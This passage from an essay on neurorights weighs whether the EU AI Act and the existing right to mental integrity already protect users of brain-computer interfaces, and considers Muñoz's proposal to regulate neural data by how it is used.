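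Elizalde Carranza thinks neurorights may be unnecessary. He argues that the AI Act already reduces many of the risks, and notes that bodies advising the United Nations and the European Parliament saw no evident need for new rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has explicitly protected "mental integrity" for years. Adding a right with nearly the same meaning could leave courts to work out how the two differ, without giving patients any new legal claims.

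He is probably correct about the rights but too confident about the Act. The Act would be hard to apply to a slanted keyboard or to a decoder that reverses its user's meaning, and its medical exception leaves patient X's case uncertain. A new constitutional right wouldn't resolve these cases either. A judge who accepted that X had a right to mental integrity would still need to know what she had agreed to, what the device did, and whether it caused the change.

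Another objection is that broad rights could slow useful treatment. A draft law to implement Chile's amendment would have applied organ donation rules to neural data. Such rules make sense for organs, which can't be copied, but they could stop researchers from pooling recordings to build a decoder that needs less calibration. Differences between US state laws cause a milder version of this problem, since a university may have to follow several sets of rules for the same recording. Supporters of neurorights can fairly reply that patients are more likely to volunteer for research if they trust the people who hold their data.

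Muñoz supports legal protection for brain data but wants the rules to depend on how people use the data, not on where it came from. He argues this mainly on behalf of researchers, but such rules would also help protect users from unwanted influence. A law could forbid companies from using signs of fatigue to time their suggestions, whether those signs came from an implant, a headband or typing speed. The woman who types with her eyes would then have the same protection as someone with electrodes in her brain.
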